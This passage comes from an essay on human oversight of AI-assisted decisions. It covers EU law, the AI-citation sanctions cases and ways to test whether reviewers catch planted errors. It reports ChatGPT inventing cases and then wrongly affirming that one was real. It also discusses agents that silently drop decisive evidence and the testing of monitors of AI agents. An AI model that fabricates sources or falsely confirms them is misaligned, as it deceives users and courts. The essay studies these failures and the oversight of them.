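Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as planned. A relief valve then opened and jammed, which let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it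 from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running and told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

Elish's article opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and to guard against the inattention that automation encourages.

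A person who gets the blame is a moral crumple zone only if they lacked the time, information or authority to do better. If an agency gives officers four minutes per case and an assistant that shows no sources, a notice that "officers remain responsible for all decisions" mostly protects the agency. But an officer who had an afternoon, the regulation and a phone could have checked the answer, so it is fair to hold them responsible for a mistake.

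### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

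For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the article also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for many high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

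Annex III includes systems intended to help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, an assistant the agency bought to help with these decisions would probably count, but a general chatbot the officer opened in a browser might not.

The reference to automation bias is unusual, since the Act names no other cognitive bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A provider can show that it displayed a warning, but it is much harder to show that an officer on their fortieth case of the day was aware of the bias. Article 14 also ensures that an officer can override an answer, but an officer who has seen no other evidence has no grounds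 for doing so.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

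Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organization cannot avoid the article merely by having an employee approve every automated result. The human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice closed another way around the rule in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the company, which would not tell her how it had weighed her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, people would have nobody to ask about their score, because SCHUFA would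 not count as having made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

The test in *SCHUFA* is what happens in practice, not who signs the decision. If officers follow an assistant almost every time, an applicant could argue that the assistant's output is the real decision. But the case concerned a numerical score that one company sent to another, and it doesn't settle how the rule applies to a chatbot's paragraph.

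Duties to give reasons are older than any of these rules and apply whether or not anyone used AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and German law requires authorities to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The person who decides must then state the reasons and the evidence behind them, but need not write a full legal opinion. Citing only an AI assistant's answer would not satisfy any of these duties.

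The law is less helpful to people who want compensation from an AI company. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but has withdrawn it, according to AIhub. New product liability rules, which take effect on December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused benefit.

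### Lawyers and judges who did not check

The best-documented failures are in law, because other people have a reason to look for them. Paseri and Durante point out in *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law* (2025) that an opponent and a third party, such as a judge, can scrutinize every legal claim. Opponents look up the cases a lawyer cites, but no one checks a benefits refusal this way unless the applicant appeals.

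| Case | Who had to answer | Omitted step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | The lawyer who did the research, the lawyer who signed, and their firm | Finding and reading the cited cases | A joint penalty of $5,000, and letters to the client and to the judges named in the fake opinions |
| *Ayinde* (England, 2025) | A barrister, and the law center that instructed her | Checking the citations against a reliable source | Costs of £2,000 each; the court referred the barrister and a solicitor to their regulators |
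| *Al-Haroun* (England, 2025, decided with *Ayinde*) | A solicitor | Checking legal research that his own client had done with AI | The court referred him to his regulator |
| Two US federal court orders (2025) | Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate | Reviewing staff drafts before release | The judges withdrew or replaced the orders and tightened their procedures |

In *Mata*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and six of the cases in the resulting brief did not exist. Schwartz then asked ChatGPT whether one of the six was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

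Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. Schwartz and LoDuca's worst mistake was to stand by the cases after the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find them, and to submit what ChatGPT presented as the text of the opinions. The judge indicated that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem then. He therefore penalized them for bad faith as well as for failing to check.

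*Ayinde* concerned a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to find them, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. When the council's lawyers asked about the cases, the law center representing him treated the problem as minor.

In the same judgment, the court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, including when someone else did the research. It likened this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* fell short of it by accepting his client's legal research when he should have checked it. Of the 45 citations in that research, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

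The judges' errors are more worrying because courts are supposed to catch other people's mistakes. In New Jersey, an intern in Judge Neals's office used ChatGPT for research on a securities case. In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order about a state law on diversity programs. Lawyers in the two cases noticed false quotations and other errors in the published orders. Both judges told the US Senate in October 2025 that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

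The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises US lawyers on generative AI, states that how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts could first compare the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every remaining contract. But a lawyer can't hand over professional judgment to the tool, and has to confirm that citations submitted to a court are correct.

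The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions and was growing by about five a day. It includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Invented cases are the easiest kind of error to prove, since anyone with access to a legal database can look for them. A brief that cites a real rule but leaves out its exception, as the assistant's paragraph does, is much less likely to appear in such a database.

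### When AI agents choose the evidence

The lawyers and the officer could all have opened the source. A person who relies on AI agents, which plan and carry out steps toward a goal on their own, may have no practical way to do that. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines this problem in warfare, where the "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper focuses on agents that combine data from drones, satellites, intercepted messages and other sources into one picture for a commander.

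Suppose a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which one. The agent might detect a little blue, the color of the hostage's clothes, in images from three cameras and name the most likely truck. Before it answers, it breaks the order into smaller goals, draws on its memory of earlier missions, and decides which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to rely on, and when to ask a person for help. Davidovic argues that the abilities that make agents useful for this work also take the important judgments away from people.

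Davidovic argues that a person's final approval of a strike is "little more than window-dressing" unless human judgment helps explain why the outcome happened. In Davidovic's comparison, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. The mistake happened mainly because the officer left out the video, not because the prosecutor filed the charges.

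Davidovic considers two other replies. People could exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, but an agent that keeps revising its own plan may act in ways that those earlier intentions no longer explain. People could also monitor the agent as it works, but it handles so much data so quickly that the monitor would have to be another AI system, which would do its own interpreting.

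The argument is conceptual, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies already use language-model agents in this way. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to pass on, but a commander can ask an analyst why they dropped a report, and the analyst can answer for that decision, as the trainee or the laboratory can. An agent may give the commander an explanation, but nobody is accountable for it.

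The police officer's file closely resembles the assistant's paragraph, which contained true statements but left out the one that mattered. But the benefits officer can phone the applicant before signing, and nobody will die in the meantime. A commander with seconds to decide and thousands of sensor readings can't make a similar check. On Kiener's account, the commander would still be answerable, because they helped cause a harm they were obliged to guard against. They could also become a moral crumple zone, answering for a choice they had no real chance to make.

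Davidovic concludes that armies can't justify using such agents for these tasks now or in the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic. The paper therefore recommends relying less on human approval as a safeguard. It proposes better testing, including tests of people and agents working together, and fixed limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

### Whether oversight rules ask too much

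Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a similar objection about civilian decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect, since people defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

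He thought the policies could do harm as well as fail. An agency that wants a flawed system can point to the official who reviews each result, and the public may accept the system because of a safeguard that does not work. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Green proposed moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and present evidence that people can carry out the oversight it plans. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

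One reply to Green is that his conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The acceptance rates described earlier come mostly from people who could check the AI's answer only against their own judgment, whereas an officer can also phone the applicant. Green could fairly respond that officers in many offices have no time for phone calls. If so, his objection still holds for those offices.

Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. An applicant may want a person to hear their side even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than a machine. But this justifies human review only if the reviewer can change the result, because a hearing has no value to the applicant if the official must confirm the refusal anyway.

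*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things a reviewer needs: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. This amends Green's position more than it refutes it. If one of these conditions is missing, the agency can try to supply it, but if it can't, it should not present the reviewer as a safeguard.

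Green is right that appointing a reviewer does not show that errors get caught. But his remedy does not replace the reviewer, because somebody still has to be able to explain the individual case. A public body can approve an assistant after careful study and still be unable to tell a particular applicant why their absence did not fall under the medical exception.

### What the officer must be able to say on appeal

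The applicant who spent 150 days abroad caring for a sick parent is a good test, because the refusal may be defensible. Suppose the officer found no definition of "medical treatment" and no earlier ruling, and asked the agency's policy office to interpret the rule. The policy office decided that the exception covers only the applicant's own treatment, so the officer refused the claim. The applicant has appealed.

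| Question at the hearing | An answer that would hold up |
|---|---|
| Which rule did you apply? | The 90-day limit and its exception for people who go abroad "for medical treatment", in the version in force on the travel dates |
| What are the facts, and how do you know? | The passport stamps show 150 days; the applicant explained by phone that the parent was having chemotherapy |
| Why does the exception not apply? | The wording could include a relative's treatment, but the policy office chose the narrower reading and gave its reasons in writing |
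| What part did AI play? | The assistant suggested the narrower reading; the officer did not treat that as a reason and referred the question |
| What would change the decision? | Proof that the applicant was also having treatment, or a ruling that the exception covers relatives |

The officer has to know that there were two readings and who chose between them, since the applicant may want to challenge that choice. The officer does not have to explain how a language model works or defend the policy office's reasons as the officer's own. The policy office can answer for its reading, just as the laboratory answers for its test.

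The answer about AI should be specific. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people learn too little from a label that only discloses the use of AI. They want disclosures to cover what the system did not do, such as check its sources or keep track of uncertainty. It would help this applicant to know that the assistant gave one reading of an unclear phrase without mentioning the other.

The officer who signed the hospital patient's refusal without checking it is in a much worse position. An honest officer would say that they did not read the exception or ask why the applicant was away, that the refusal was wrong, and that the agency will restore the payments. *Mata* suggests that it is better to admit this when the applicant first complains than to spend months defending the paragraph. If a manager limited the officer to four minutes for the case, that manager should also be at the hearing.

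## Testing whether human review works

The agency could reply to the applicant that an officer reviews everything the assistant writes. That is reassuring only if officers catch the assistant's errors, and the agency may never have measured whether they do.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organization follows the AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can go through a checklist, such as whether someone has told the reviewers about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers can observe reviewers at work and count how many wrong outputs they detect and override. The checklist costs less, but the officer who signed the hospital patient's refusal might have passed every item on it. Counting takes expertise, and its results may not apply to another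 office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing reviewers where the checklist leaves doubt.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

The easiest figure to collect is how often officers accept the assistant's answer. Suppose the assistant is right in 95 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, and three officers review its work. The first accepts every answer. The second checks the answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 1% of the right ones. The third rejects 4% of answers at random to give the impression of checking them.

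| Officer | Wrong answers corrected (of 5) | Right answers overturned (of 95) | Agreement with the assistant | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Checks | 3 | 0.95 | 96% | 97% |
| Rejects 4% at random | 0.2 | 3.8 | 96% | 91% |

The officer who checks and the one who rejects at random have the same agreement rate, but the second makes almost three times as many mistakes. In the notation of the checking rule, where p is the share of wrong answers, d the chance of correcting one and f the chance of overturning a right one,

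agreement = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

accuracy = 1 − p + pd − (1 − p)f.

Correcting an error lowers agreement and raises accuracy, while spoiling a right answer lowers both. The agreement rate can't separate the two.

Under data protection guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An auditor who read "routinely" as "nearly always" would object to the best officer in the table, who applies the recommendation 96% of the time.

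Complete agreement over many cases is evidence that a reviewer isn't checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The officer who checks would go 20 cases without an override about 45% of the time, but 100 cases only about 2% of the time.

### Switching and holding

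A better measure uses only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates for such cases. "Relative AI reliance" is how often a person who began with the wrong answer switches to correct advice. "Relative self-reliance" is how often a person who began with the right answer keeps it when the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each.

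Suppose an officer decides 100 test cases, sees the assistant's answers, and then gives a final decision on each. In 40 cases the officer was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and the officer switched in 36 of them, a rate of 0.90. In 20 cases the officer was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the officer kept the right answer in only 5, a rate of 0.25. In the other 40 cases they agreed from the start, so those cases can't be used to measure reliance.

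The officer scored 0.90 for switching to right advice but also switched in 15 of the 20 cases where switching was a mistake, as one would expect from passivity. The 0.90 alone is therefore not evidence of good judgment. Someone who gave way in every disagreement would score 1 for switching to right advice and 0 for resisting wrong advice, and someone who ignored the assistant would score the reverse, but neither would have told good advice from bad. The gap between how often a person switches to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice is a better measure of that ability.

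Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, and some participants also saw which words had influenced the advice.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer in the example | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
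| Hotel reviews, advice with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

Schemmer and colleagues took the high rate of holding firm in the advice-only group, 71.9%, as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the 1.5-point gap suggests that these people mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was good or bad. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Like the officer, who gives in too easily, they were not very good at telling when to switch, though they switched too rarely.

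Neither rate can be calculated unless the person records a judgment before seeing the advice. If an officer's final decision matches a correct answer from the assistant, the officer may have followed it or may have known already. If it matches a wrong answer, the officer may have abandoned a correct judgment because of the advice or may have been wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the difference between these last two cases also matters ethically. But writing down a first judgment may make people more independent, so the rates could look better in a test than in an office where the answer appears first.

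Combining the two rates into one score makes it hard to tell whether reviewers are catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An office that tracked only the overall score might have thought its reviewers were getting better at catching errors.

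The important cases are also rare in ordinary work. In the earlier example of an officer who decides before seeing the answer, the officer was right and the assistant wrong in only 4 cases out of 100. Collecting 20 such cases would mean going through about 500 and establishing the right answer in each. Even then, a result of 5 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%.

### Planting errors

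An agency can get results faster by planting seeded errors, which are known wrong answers placed in a test to see whether reviewers catch them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists a similar option in its *Human review* guidance, which calls it "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

The agency first needs errors like those its assistant makes. The best source is wrong answers discovered on appeal. Many of the test errors should be omissions, like the missing medical exception, because these are hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. People also struggle to catch omissions, according to *For the record*, a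 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, because they have to notice something that isn't there.

Airports have long used planted errors and have run into some of the difficulties. Many use software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot bad fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. A benefits agency would have the same problem if its planted answers cited a regulation that every officer knows doesn't exist.

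The next step is to make sure the error can't hurt anyone. The safest material is a closed case whose correct outcome the agency has already established. Someone changes the name and dates, attaches the wrong answer, and puts the file in an officer's queue, while the software blocks any decision on it from taking effect. If the agency uses a live case, a named person has to withdraw the planted answer before a letter goes out or a payment stops. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't affect individuals or make the operators' work worse.

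Officers should know about the tests, but not which files are tests. Secret testing would damage trust, and officers may reasonably want to know how their employer will use the scores. But knowing about the tests could make them more careful than usual, so the results may overstate how many real errors they catch. Spreading the planted files over several months should reduce this effect.

It also makes the test more realistic, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and kept the results out of official reports. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case. Even with the additions, only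 about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers.

Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The two settings differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agency that tests officers on a training day, with wrong answers in half the files, will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in their normal work. Planting 30 errors among 3,000 ordinary files would be a fairer test.

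### Scoring the test

The test should include correct answers as well as planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, overturning every rating they disagreed with would reduce errors only if more than about 18% of the AI's ratings were wrong. The experts caught 55% of errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

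The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had noticed a problem. An agency should therefore score the decision an officer signs, not the doubts the officer mentions. If an officer writes "seems harsh?" in the margin but still refuses the claim, the agency should count the error as missed.

Rejecting a correct AI answer can have serious consequences. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which an AI system read mammograms first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those 45, the radiologist dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged. A test that counted only the AI's errors would have overlooked all 13.

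The agency also needs enough planted errors to draw a conclusion. Suppose officers catch none of 30. The true catch rate may not be zero, since officers who caught 10% of such errors would still miss all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To find the highest catch rate that remains plausible, statisticians look for the rate u at which this result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − u)³⁰ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

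*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit after n tries at roughly 3/n, which is 10% for 30 errors. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small u, the logarithm of 1 − u is about −u. Drug safety specialists use the rule too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

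The rule also works in the other direction. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 10% of such errors, and it would take 300 catches in a row to bring that figure down to 1%. Results in the middle are less precise. Catching 12 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 23% to 59%, so a test of this size can show that review has largely stopped working but can't rank two fairly good officers. These estimates assume that the planted errors are independent. If all 30 files leave out the same exception, the result is closer to that of one test than of 30.

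### What happens after the test

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners spotted 88% of the projected threats on average. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. An agency could copy this, but a low score may not be the officer's fault. The EDPS wants failures to trigger a review of the whole system, "not scapegoating". If officers with four minutes per case catch 10% of planted errors and officers with 20 minutes catch 60%, the low scores are more likely due to the schedule than to the staff.

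The agency should repeat the test when the assistant, the regulation or the staff changes. It should also compare the results with real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people find each defect in an AI system's work during review, after review, or once the work is in use. The agency would count errors that surface on appeal in the last group. This record would leave out errors that nobody finds, and a seeded test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

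Even companies that build AI seem not to have published such tests of their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that these companies have planted failures to test the software that monitors their AI agents, but finds no comparable public test of the people who review what that software flags. Apollo proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the software and the reviewers. It cites airport screening and clinical laboratories as precedents. US laboratories face sanctions if they don't process samples whose results they don't know in advance.

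*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The trials described in earlier sections, in which physicians received planted errors, come closer to real work, but the physicians still diagnosed written cases. A catch rate from any of these trials gives the agency a reason to run its own test, but it can't replace the result of that test.

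### Signs that are easier to collect

Seeded tests take effort, so managers may prefer signs that software can record automatically. These signs can help find decisions that need a second look, but each is easy to misread and most are easy to fake.

Review time is useful evidence mainly when it is short. An officer who signs a refusal 20 seconds after opening the file has not spent ten minutes reading the regulation, but one who takes half an hour may or may not have read it. If the agency sets a minimum time, officers can leave the file open and do something else until it passes.

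Opening sources is better evidence, though it partly reflects how much a person already distrusted the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and people who used its explanations tended to trust it more, although both links were fairly weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An officer who opens sources only when an answer looks odd will miss errors that look normal. Officers who know that the agency counts clicks can also open the regulation without reading it.

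Software can also compare an officer's reasons with the assistant's text. A close match is a warning sign, but two people who quote the same rule correctly will also use the same words. Officers could get around the check by asking another chatbot to reword the assistant's text.

Comparisons between AI drafts and the versions people approve are hard to interpret, as medical notes show. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The unedited notes may have been accurate, and the physician who changed the most may have disliked the style. A small correction can also matter more than extensive rewriting. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI-drafted discharge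 note mentioned a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the mention, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

The ICO recommends logging every override with the reason for it, which gives auditors a record to check. But if the agency set a target for the number of overrides, an officer could meet it by rejecting answers at random. Measures of how officers review, such as override counts, work best when the agency uses them to choose files for a full recheck and does not reward or punish anyone for the numbers.

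### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A good test result may not last if officers get out of practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people to see what happens when AI help stops. In one trial, some participants could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with five reading-comprehension problems, while others worked alone. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. The session took about 13 minutes.

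On those last three problems, people who had just had AI help solved 76%, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 8% of the problems, compared with 1%, so giving up accounts for about half the difference. Trials with fraction problems had similar results. In one, people who had asked the AI for direct answers did worst, and worse than they had before the AI was available.

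Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Other explanations are possible. The people without AI had practiced on five more problems, which may have helped them on the last three. And people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

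The trials give reason to worry that reviewers will become less persistent in the short run. An officer who has just accepted ten tidy answers may be quicker to give up on a hospital letter that doesn't settle the matter. But the trials don't show that officers lose their skills over months or years. The participants used AI only briefly and were tested immediately afterwards. They also solved problems from scratch rather than checking answers, and nobody's income depended on the result.

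Some evidence from learners suggests a longer-lasting effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study of chess students in which those who could get AI help whenever they wanted were still behind weeks after the training ended. This finding applies more directly to a new officer who has used the assistant since the first day than to one who spent 20 years reading regulations without it.

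An agency can measure its own officers without waiting for long-term research. Both the EDPS and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommend testing people periodically without the system, and the latter also recommends scheduled practice. A few times a year, the agency could give each officer some closed cases without an AI answer and compare the results with those from the seeded tests. Officers who find the medical exception when they work alone, but miss it when the assistant leaves it out, still have the skill and aren't using it. More time per case, or a chance to decide before the answer appears, is likely to help them more than extra training. Officers who miss the exception both times need practice in reading the regulation.
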